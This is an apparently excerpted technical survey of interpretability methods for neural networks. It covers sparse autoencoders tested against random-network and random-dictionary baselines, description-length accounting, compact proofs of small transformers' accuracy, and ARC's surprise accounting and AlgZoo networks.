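They therefore trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 decoder directions of another SAE, treating each direction as a vector to decompose. It had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active per direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into several meta-latents, including ones for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

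The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a latent like Einstein is not just the sum of its parts. A bit count gives a rough estimate of how much the parts matter, assuming evenly spread variance, 7-bit strengths and a final error of 1%. Sending the 49,152 directions separately takes about 125 million bits. Sending the meta-latents first, then each direction as four meta-latents plus a correction, takes about 113 million. The shared parts therefore make the dictionary about 10% shorter, and most of the remaining bits describe what is specific to each latent. That is reasonable if the network stores facts about Einstein that are not true of other famous German scientists.

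One response to splitting is to keep several levels of detail in the same dictionary. The nested dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs are a step toward this, and Michaud and colleagues cite two designs from 2025 that build in a hierarchy. If a dictionary has latents for both "scientist" and "Einstein" and records how they are related, the finer latent adds to the coarser one instead of replacing it. A hierarchy still needs a finest level, and a level of detail that shortens the total description of a large sample may not shorten that of a small one.

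Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They regard the choice of dictionary size as subjective, and advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that works best for the task. The latents still aren't arbitrary, since whether Einstein's direction lies close to the direction for scientists is a fact about the network. But the advice gives no way to choose a size in advance, and description length can conflict with the researcher's purpose. A feature that appears once in a million tokens would be used 300 times in 300 million tokens, about half as often as needed to justify including it in the GPT-2 example. Someone studying a rare and dangerous behaviour would want that latent anyway, and could justify its inclusion by choosing text in which the behaviour is common.

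## Comparisons with raw neurons, random networks and random dictionaries

A dictionary can be sparse, accurate and readable without revealing anything that a network has learned. Language has a sparse structure, which even an untrained network might pass on. The metric may also be too easy to score well on, or the dictionary may be flexible enough to fit almost any set of vectors. Researchers check for these problems with null comparisons, in which they apply the same method where there is nothing learned to find and see how far the score falls. An interpretability score of 0.90 is weak evidence of learned structure if a dictionary that has learned nothing scores 0.87.

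### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. One copy had the weights from before training. Another had each trained weight matrix replaced with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. A third kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that first represent each token, but had noise everywhere else. As a control, they also fed the trained network fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector every time it appeared.

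For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents, then used those descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the latent. Trained and randomised networks had similar scores, which overlapped in the largest model, while the control scored near chance. The randomised networks were also much closer to the trained ones than to the control in explained variance. The interpretability gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Prediction loss is not useful for this comparison, because a random network predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

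Bits per token would also have failed this test, because all the main SAEs for a given network have the same number of latents, with 32 active, and so have the same length under the simple formula. If their explained variance is also similar, correcting the error takes a similar number of bits.

Token entropy did separate the trained networks from the randomised ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated it most, added up its activation on each distinct token, and computed the entropy of that distribution. A latent that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained networks. It tended to be lower in the randomised ones, because many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. High entropy alone is not a good sign, since the control had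 it too. But Heap and colleagues saw some latents in the trained network that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, which they did not see in the random networks.

Commenters in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* had offered a similar explanation for the high scores. A latent for a single token is the easiest kind to describe, because "active on this token" predicts it almost perfectly. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic had tried random weights in 2023. Bricken and colleagues found latents for single tokens such as "span" and "file" in their random one-layer model. They could not interpret some others, which responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code.

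The structure of the input may explain why a random network yields readable latents at all. Suppose each input is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of a few active features and D holds their directions. If the network multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

Heap and colleagues found that synthetic sparse data remained sparse after passing through a small random MLP, although its features had new directions. Gaussian noise also became easier to describe sparsely, so random networks may create some sparse structure as well as preserve it. The experiments do not show which effect matters more in a transformer.

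An SAE with latents for single tokens may therefore describe a random network correctly, since such a network does little more than carry the tokens forward, but the description is far longer than necessary. A sender could transmit the fully randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model as a program and a random seed, in about 800,000 bits if the program is 100 kilobytes. The decoder of a single SAE for that model has 262,144 directions of 4,096 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, it takes about 17 billion bits, over 20,000 times as many.

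Other tests show a large difference between trained and random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for 175 features in a network's activation dimensions, without a dictionary. For Qwen 3.5-4B, the score was 0.801 with trained weights and 0.608 with random ones. None of the 175 features reached the threshold of 0.75 in the random Qwen network, while 11 reached it in a random version of Mistral 7B.

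### Dictionaries with random directions

In most of Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic tests, SAEs recovered few of the true features. They also ran a null comparison on real language models, keeping the trained network but randomising parts of the SAE. In the frozen-decoder version, the directions are random and fixed, so training can only affect when the SAE uses each one. In the frozen-encoder version, the patterns to which latents respond are random, and training sets only their thresholds and decoder directions. In the soft-frozen decoder version, each direction may move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This idea came from observing that, after 5% of its training steps, an SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its directions had hardly moved.

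Besides reconstruction and interpretability, the evaluation covered sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing measures how well the single best latent detects a concept, such as a profession or a programming language. Causal editing swaps latent values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks whether the network then gives Japan as the country of Paris but still gives French as its language.

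On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, restricted BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. For probing they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, and for editing 0.73, compared with 0.72. However, the probing and editing scores come from different restricted versions.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
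| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No restricted SAE comes close to the trained one on both probing and editing. Guessing scores 0.5 on probing. An edit that changes nothing should also score about 0.5, because the editing score averages how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it leaves other facts alone. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore only slightly better than no edit. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so similar scores there are not very informative.

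The appendix reports significance tests for 30 comparisons between trained and restricted SAEs, with three training runs of each. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. The probing and editing differences were therefore not significant in 19 of 60 cases, which is nearly a third, though Korznikov and colleagues describe it as roughly a quarter. With only three runs, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance. Trained SAEs are usually better, but often by less than one would expect if the metrics measured what the SAE had learned.

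The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent could line up exactly with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but partial alignment may be enough for editing and reconstruction. When they required a similarity of 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.691 and editing to 0.681, while probing fell only slightly, to 0.637.

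The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner test of how much a large dictionary can achieve through flexibility alone. If an SAE had to use the same 160 random directions for every token, they would capture about 7% of the variance on average (160 out of 2,304 dimensions). With 73,728 random directions, it can use a different set of 160 for each token, out of about 10⁴⁹⁴ possible sets. Explained variance then rises to 43% with uniformly random directions, or to the table's 57% when the random directions have the same covariance as the activations. At least half of the trained SAE's explained variance can therefore be achieved without learning any directions. The good probing score is less surprising, because probing depends only on when latents are active, and the frozen-decoder SAE has a trained encoder.

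### Whether the metrics are at fault

Both groups of researchers present their results as criticism of the metrics, and neither concludes that SAEs learn nothing. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, supports this reading with an audit of SAEBench, the test suite that Korznikov and colleagues used for probing and editing. He ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, and estimated from the spread of results that single-latent probing scores must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The reported gap between the trained and random dictionaries was 0.03, which is below that threshold. A newer version of the test uses 113 datasets instead of five and can detect differences of 0.004, so the comparison would be worth repeating with it. For interpretability the threshold was 0.016, which suggests that the gap between scores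 of 0.87 and 0.90 is real, though small.

Chanin also used synthetic data to check whether the metrics track the recovery of true features. Single-latent probing tracked it fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70 when the concept was one of the features the SAE should have learned. But when the probe could use 16 latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, even though their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Such a test is so easy that a random dictionary could score close to a trained one.

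Two other metrics in the collection did much worse. They measure how removing latents affects a classifier, and at some settings their scores fell as an SAE trained. One of them ranked a perfect dictionary, made from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

If the metrics are this unreliable, a random dictionary's good score is weak evidence against SAEs. The case that SAEs work is also weaker, because researchers have used the same metrics to support it.

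### Sending a random decoder as a seed

Explained variance separated trained from restricted SAEs in every comparison, and description length can be used to judge whether the difference justifies a trained decoder. A sender and receiver with the same random-number generator can build the same random decoder from a short seed. A trained decoder has to be sent in full, so its lower error must save at least as many bits as it takes to send the decoder.

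Korznikov and colleagues did not count bits. The figures below apply the earlier formulas to their BatchTopK results at layer 12, with 16 bits per decoder number, 7 bits per strength and evenly spread error. The trained decoder has 73,728 × 2,304 numbers, or 2.72 billion bits. The better random decoder leaves 43% of the variance unexplained, compared with 14.8% for the trained one, so bringing it to the same accuracy takes up to

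(2,304/2) × log₂(0.43/0.148) ≈ 1,773 bits per token.

At that rate, the trained decoder saves as many bits as its own description takes after about 1.5 million tokens. The table spreads the decoder's description length over the 500 million tokens on which the SAEs trained. Every version also needs 3,707 bits per token for its active latents.

| Decoder | Sent once (millions of bits) | Correction (bits per token) | Total (bits per token) |
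|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 2,718 | 0 | 3,713 |
| Soft-frozen | 2,593 | 621 | 4,333 |
| Random, with the activations' covariance | 42 | 1,773 | 5,480 |
| Random, uniform | almost 0 | 2,241 | 5,948 |

The corrections are upper limits, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. Over 500 million tokens, sending the trained decoder adds only 5.4 bits per token, so it shortens the total description if its directions save six bits per token. Description length therefore distinguishes a trained dictionary from a random one more clearly than probing or editing does.

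The soft-frozen decoder can't be sent as a seed alone, because the receiver also needs to know how far each direction has moved. Knowing that a direction has a similarity of at least 0.8 to a known vector saves about 1,700 of its 36,864 bits, or 5%, so the decoder takes almost as many bits to send as a fully learned one.

A random dictionary is still a weak baseline, because the random decoders do far worse than the linear code used earlier for GPT-2, which has no dictionary. At the trained SAE's level of error, that linear code would need at most 3,175 bits per token here, fewer than the SAE's 3,713. Ignoring the order of the latents would bring the SAE down to about 2,767.

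### Raw neurons

A network's own neurons need no separate dictionary, and a description that keeps all of them has no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons in their 18-layer network by setting neuron activations below a threshold to zero. They found that strongly active neurons are easier to interpret, so raising the threshold leaves fewer, more interpretable neurons but increases the error. Both CLTs and separate transcoders for each layer clearly beat the neurons on reconstruction error, sparsity and interpretability at every threshold. The researchers note that tracing circuits through neurons can still produce useful insights.

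In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "like" over "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". They estimated how much each unit affects the difference between the network's scores for the two verb forms, kept the units with the largest effects, and set the rest to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the difference, about as many units as in the circuits made of SAE latents.

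Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the MLP's output, after its second matrix multiplication. Arora and colleagues used the values between the two multiplications, which are the neurons proper, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They also changed the attribution method, which estimates each unit's effect. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the network's sensitivity to a unit over several points between two inputs, which can be noisy in deep networks. They instead used RelP, which calculates the sensitivity once, in a version of the network whose nonlinear steps behave linearly for that input. With integrated gradients, SAE latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons, but RelP closed that gap.

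The two results are compatible because the papers measured different things. Ameisen and colleagues measured how well a few units reproduce everything the MLPs produce on varied text, whereas Arora and colleagues measured how few units carry one distinction in sentences that follow a few templates. The average activations already supply what those sentences have in common, so the 200 neurons only have to carry whether the verb should be singular or plural. The papers also selected neurons differently, since Ameisen and colleagues used a threshold, which removes weakly active neurons even when they affect the answer. Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen and colleagues never tried the simplest baseline, tracing circuits through all the neurons without a threshold. But Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs, not CLTs, so their results don't show how CLTs would do on the same task.

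The result of such a comparison also depends on the metric. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiment, the most active neurons did better than a transcoder on predictions but worse on squared error.

Arora and colleagues then traced how the network answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this one, their method selected 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", which match the groups that Anthropic's researchers had found in another model with a CLT. Rescaling five of the six groups changed the network's top answer. On most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron could make the network name the state instead of its capital. These effects are good evidence about the chosen neurons, but most of the 257 remain unexplained. Arora and colleagues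 acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

A circuit of neurons takes fewer bits to describe than a circuit of the same number of SAE latents. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so naming 200 of them takes about 3,760 bits, not counting their positions in the text. The SAEs in the comparison have eight latents per dimension, or about a million over all 32 layers, so naming 200 takes 4,000 bits. A receiver who has the network already has its neurons, but would also need the SAEs' decoders, which contain 4.3 billion numbers, more than half as many as the network. If the circuits are equally small, the SAE justifies its extra description length only if its latents are easier to understand or give smaller circuits on other tasks.

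### Trivial decompositions

Some decompositions explain nothing but still do well on some of the usual criteria. The simplest is the identity, which treats each of GPT-2's 768 activation coordinates as a separate unit. It has no error and needs no decoder, but counting active units rules it out because nearly all 768 are active on every token.

Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the axes so that the first captures as much of the variance as possible, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. For any number of fixed directions, no other choice gives a lower squared error. L0 rules PCA out because almost every component is active on every token. The rotation takes only 590,000 numbers, so its length does not rule PCA out, and the linear code shows that the bits per token don't either.

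Another reason to reject a rotated basis does not depend on a preference for sparsity. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so a rotated axis that mixes neurons does not correspond to a separate step of the computation. The experiment by Arora and colleagues illustrates how much this can matter. Circuits built from an MLP's output coordinates needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from its neurons, even though the output is just a linear transformation of the neurons' activations.

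A lookup table that memorises the dataset would have one active latent per token and no error, so it would beat any SAE on L0 and squared error. Counting the length of its decoder rules it out, as does testing it on new text.

The seed argument also allows a more extreme code, which follows from Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression. Suppose the sender and receiver use a seed to generate a list of random vectors, and for each token the sender transmits the index of the vector closest to the activation. To leave 7% of the variance in GPT-2's vectors unexplained, the list would need at most about 2¹⁴⁷³ entries, so each index would take about 1,473 bits, the same as the linear code. The list would be far too long to search, but in principle the code has one active latent per token, a decoder that takes almost no bits to describe, and the same accuracy on new text. It even satisfies independent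 additivity, because only one latent is active at a time. Only the requirement that a person can understand each latent rules it out, since no one could label that many entries. In the accounting of Gauderis and colleagues, the work of labeling them belongs to L_int, the interpretation complexity.

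## Complete explanations of very small models, counted in bits

Dictionaries for language models always leave some error. In a network with at most a few thousand parameters, researchers can instead try to explain everything that matters for its accuracy, and count the bits needed to describe every part of the explanation and whatever it misses.

### Proofs that a network is accurate

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 parameters (calculated from the published dimensions). On average, they give the right answer for 99.92% of sequences.

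The networks all work in much the same way. The attention head attends to every number in the sequence, and each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The head then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one sequence in 7,000.

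To test this explanation, the researchers turned it into proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some value. Each proof starts with a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never gives a number above the true accuracy. Running the calculation on a particular network then gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. The general argument is short, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

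The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. The cubic proof, whose length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, relies on attention taking a weighted average. This means that if the network is right on certain simple sequences, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix them. Subcubic proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, so they can check the worst case for a whole group of small numbers at once.

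| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Subcubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Subcubic, attention reduced to its main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| The same, without multiplying the attention matrices together | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The cubic proof is about 4 million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The advantage grows with the length of the sequence. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees at least 88.4% accuracy.

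Unexplained dimensions are the numbers that a proof treats as unknown and must check by calculation. Brute force treats the network as a table with 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers in total. The cubic proof has far fewer unknowns, but still more than the network has parameters, because it works with the large tables produced by multiplying smaller weight matrices. Only proofs whose guaranteed accuracy is below 70% leave clearly fewer unknowns than the network has parameters. Even the subcubic proof takes about 250 operations per parameter, so these proofs are short compared with checking every input but not compared with the network's own description.

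Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that this method can evaluate causal explanations however they were found. It is also stricter than most tests of interpretability. Researchers usually replace the unexplained parts of a network with averages or random values and check how well it still works, whereas a proof must hold even if those parts take the most harmful values possible.

### Why the bounds loosen

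Some of the lost accuracy comes from combining worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of a network adds k to a score and another subtracts k, where k can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0. But a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately uses k = 0 for the first and k = 10 for the second, which gives a lower bound of −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the minimum. Without that step, the subcubic proof guarantees only 34.9% accuracy instead of 70.2%.

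Errors with no apparent structure are harder to deal with. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and after the researchers removed the main patterns from each, the remainders looked like noise. In the network they examined most closely, multiplying the remainders together shows that the noise changes the difference between any two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. The scores of neighbouring whole numbers differ by about 7 (calculated from the published figures), so the noise is harmless.

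A shorter proof has to skip that multiplication and bound the noise from each matrix separately. If it assumes that the four matrices' directions of greatest stretch line up, the bound is 43. A bound based on the overall size of each matrix takes less computation but is 2,732, about six times the difference between the scores of 0 and 63. The best method the researchers found gives 5.7, and a version that never multiplies the matrices together gives 97. This difference is why the last proof in the table guarantees so little.

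The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation for why random errors don't build up from one part of a network to the next. An error node in an attribution graph avoids this problem by supplying the exact correction for one prompt, but a proof has to cover every input.

Across all 102 proof strategies, those that used more understanding tended to give weaker guarantees, because the researchers used that understanding to shorten the proofs. Among proofs of the same kind, the relationship was reversed, with tighter guarantees for networks whose attention scores came closer to depending on size alone. In the clearest case, this accounted for only 41% of the variation between networks.

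The researchers could not shorten the proof at all for one part of the network. The head has to copy 64 different tokens through only 32 dimensions, and they could not check that it does so without multiplying out the matrices. They attribute this partly to not understanding how the copying works. A proof can therefore show where an explanation is incomplete, which a reconstruction error averaged over the whole network does not.

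### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, considers proofs about large networks unworkable. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (Hilton, 2024) sets out ARC's alternative. A heuristic explanation gives a best guess about a system by assuming that it has no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For example, treating the digits of π as random gives the guess that a tenth of them are zeros, which nobody has proved. Anyone can revise the guess by pointing out more structure.

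ARC produced a heuristic explanation of the networks that find the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of assuming their worst-case values. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved minimums are. However, such an estimate can be wrong if the researchers have overlooked some structure, such as errors that reinforce one another.

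Surprise accounting measures the quality of a heuristic explanation in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the things that had to be true of the system for the explanation to work. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. The two terms correspond to a proof's length and the tightness of its bound, but both are in bits, so they can be added.

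Hilton's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its upper and lower halves are trees of seven gates each that read the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each input. Each TRUE adds one bit of surprise, so the total is 256 bits.

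Looking at the final gate helps. It is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. Each TRUE is now worth only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, and the total is

1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits

There is also a pattern in the NOT gates. Each of the 15 places in the upper half where a NOT gate could go has a counterpart in the lower half. At the eight places next to the inputs, exactly one of the two has a NOT gate. At the other seven, either both have one or neither does. Each of these matches costs 1 bit, which brings the explanation to 16 bits. The two halves therefore start with opposite signals, but if the AND and OR gates are random, the correlation halves at each of the three layers of gates, from −1 to −0.125. This raises the probability of TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, and the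 total becomes

16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits

The extra 15 bits save barely more than they cost. But every AND gate in the upper half also has an OR gate as its counterpart in the lower half, and every OR gate has an AND. These seven matches cost 7 bits and complete the explanation. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), so the lower half computes the exact opposite of the upper half. One of the two is always TRUE, and no surprise is left:

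23 + 0 = 23 bits

Hilton built the circuit by choosing the upper half at random and making the lower half its negation. The chance that a random circuit would have all 23 matches is one in 2²³, or about one in 8 million. The explanation therefore takes as many bits as it took to select the circuit, so there is no reason to expect a better one.

### How surprise accounting differs from MDL

The two terms resemble a two-part code, but Hilton said in an online discussion that MDL chooses a model for a dataset, while surprise accounting evaluates explanations of an existing system. If the dataset were the 256 inputs with their outputs, MDL would choose a far simpler circuit that always outputs TRUE. That circuit predicts the data perfectly but doesn't explain why the original circuit behaves as it does. The same objection applies to the shortest version of Gauderis and colleagues' animal classifier.

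Surprise accounting also allows lookup tables, which the earlier methods tried to exclude. ARC accepts a lookup table unless another explanation has lower total surprise. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, a lookup table may be the explanation with the lowest total surprise. If the network generalises, an explanation that uses how it does so may have a lower total.

Another reader pointed out that the circuit example starts from a fact already checked on every input, whereas the important question about a real network is whether it will ever do something dangerous. Hilton suggested using samples to establish a weaker fact, finding the best explanation for it, and then working out what that explanation implies for untested cases. For instance, someone who knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE at least 99% of the time would probably find the same 23-bit explanation, which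 implies that the circuit always outputs TRUE.

### The choice of reference class

When a reader asked why noticing an OR gate should count as exactly 1 bit, Hilton agreed that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. The count assumes that the circuit comes from a reference class, a set of possible circuits in which each gate is equally likely to be AND or OR and each possible NOT gate is equally likely to be present or absent. Hilton said that ARC was preparing a paper on the problem but that the central issue was unresolved.

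The same dependence on language affects every description length. If each gate could also have been an XOR, identifying which of the three types it is would take 1.58 bits, and the full explanation would take about 27.7 bits instead of 23 (a calculation for this example, not Hilton's). That would still be far better than no explanation or noticing only the final gate. But the two intermediate explanations differ by only 0.08 bits, which is too little for their ranking to hold reliably under such changes.

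ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* attempts to state its principle precisely for one fixed reference class, random reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. By a rough count, a random circuit has 2ⁿ exceptions, or 1,024 when n is 10, so a circuit with none would be an extraordinary coincidence.

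The conjecture is that a fast algorithm can recognise every such circuit when given a suitable explanation, and that for 99% of random circuits, no explanation would make it accept. The second condition rules out an algorithm that accepts everything. This avoids the arbitrary choice only for one family of circuits. The explanation may also be much longer than the circuit, as long as its length grows no faster than some power of the circuit's size.

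### AlgZoo

In January 2026, ARC applied surprise accounting to trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For that task, ARC used recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a short list of hidden values h with the same weights at every step:

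h_new = ReLU(W h + w x)

Here x is the latest number. After the last one, another matrix turns the hidden values into a score for each position.

The smallest network ARC analysed in detail has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 attempts on random inputs. Since ReLU is linear on either side of zero, the difference between the two output scores has the form

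a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of possible inputs. ARC counts the surprise as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of all 10 parameters and for whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size, which together determine how the regions are arranged.
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of four regions, which ensures the right answer there.
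- 22 bits for the other two regions, where the right answer changes along the line x₀ = x₁. The network is accurate there only if a₀ and a₁ are almost equal, and they match to within one part in 2¹¹, which costs 11 bits in each region.

The explanation also predicts the network's error rate almost exactly, so practically no surprise remains, and the total is about 40 bits. Storing the 10 parameters at 16 bits each would take 160 bits. The explanation is shorter because most of the parameters' digits don't affect the network's accuracy.

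ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. For example, if only one in 2⁴⁰ randomly chosen networks did as well, selecting one would take 40 bits. For the 10-parameter network, ARC thinks it plausible that the two quantities match, because training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ almost equal, but ARC did not measure the optimisation separately. Using the analysis, the researchers also wrote down by hand a network that is always right and whose weights are all 1 or −1.

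Checking regions one by one would not work for a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the network's weights, which is an upper limit on the bits of optimisation. The researchers therefore used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks for a network with 32 parameters, which takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. They think they understand this network more or less fully, but they are less sure of that than they are for the smaller one.

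They do not fully understand a network with 432 parameters, which has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They can describe five of its neurons approximately:

| Neuron | Approximate value after each step |
|---|---|
| 2 | Largest number before the latest one |
| 4 | How much the latest number raised the maximum |
| 7 | Largest number so far, minus the latest |
| 6 | The same, leaving the second-latest number out of the maximum |
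| 1 | The same, leaving the third-latest number out of the maximum |

The maximum counts as zero if every number is negative. Leaving a number out lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons are densely connected, and the researchers could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one. The small errors in their descriptions also add up as the neurons become more complex.

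### Competing with random sampling

ARC turned the 432-parameter network into a public challenge with an easier test than full understanding. Running the network on random inputs gives an estimate of its accuracy. With 10,000 inputs, the typical error is about 0.2 percentage points (calculated from the accuracy of 95.3%). The challenge is to produce a mechanistic estimate, meaning one deduced from the weights, that is at least as good for the same amount of computing. Since one estimate could be right by luck, the method has to work on average over versions of the network with noise added to their weights.

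In the online discussion of AlgZoo, one commenter found that four neurons closely followed a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network became 100% accurate when every input except the two largest was set to zero. That commenter later worked out how the network processes each pair of positions for the two largest numbers, treating the computation as a series of linear steps once the pattern of active neurons is known. In reply, ARC's side asked for an estimate of the accuracy that deduces correlations from the weights instead of observing them by running the network. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate that meets the challenge.

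ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference between deduction and sampling with an example. Suppose a simple analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Someone using sampling would conclude that the average is 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only those 100 inputs as 1 and keep the estimate of 0 for the rest, because its analysis of the network's structure gives no reason to expect anything else.

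Deduction is most useful for rare events. Suppose a network does something catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so observing the catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸ random inputs. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, using about 3 million inputs in total.

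ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that lets a mechanistic estimator match sampling, and that the explanation's length needs to grow at most in proportion to the number of parameters. An explanation could pass this test by stating the average output, so ARC requires good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the same network, too many for a short explanation to list all the answers.

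The conjecture has its strongest support in untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a mechanistic method that beats sampling on wide MLPs with random weights. The method calculates the means, variances and higher-order correlations of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, but in practice a small share of these operations takes most of the running time. ARC reported partial progress in 2025 on two-layer MLPs with a trained second layer. Random recurrent networks were still an open problem, and ARC expected them to be much harder because the same weights act at every step. The 432-parameter network is both recurrent and trained.

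### From small networks to language models

ARC argues that language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so fully understanding networks this small is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. The argument is convincing if the goal is a complete explanation, but it doesn't rule out useful partial explanations, such as finding the latents involved in a refusal without accounting for every other use of the same weights.

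Part of the method depends on having a formula for the distribution of inputs. Gross and colleagues gave every sequence the same probability, and ARC drew its inputs from a normal distribution, so both could calculate averages over all possible inputs. Nobody has such a formula for human text, so a mechanistic estimate of a language model's prediction loss would need a description of the text as well as the network, and errors in that description would add to the total surprise.

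The limit on optimisation applies to networks of any size, and for GPT-2 it is 1.98 billion bits, the size of its weights. If explaining GPT-2 took 4 bits per parameter, as for AlgZoo's 10-parameter network, the explanation would be about 500 million bits long. There is no particular reason to expect the same rate, but this estimate suggests that even a fully successful explanation of a small language model could be far too long for a person to read.

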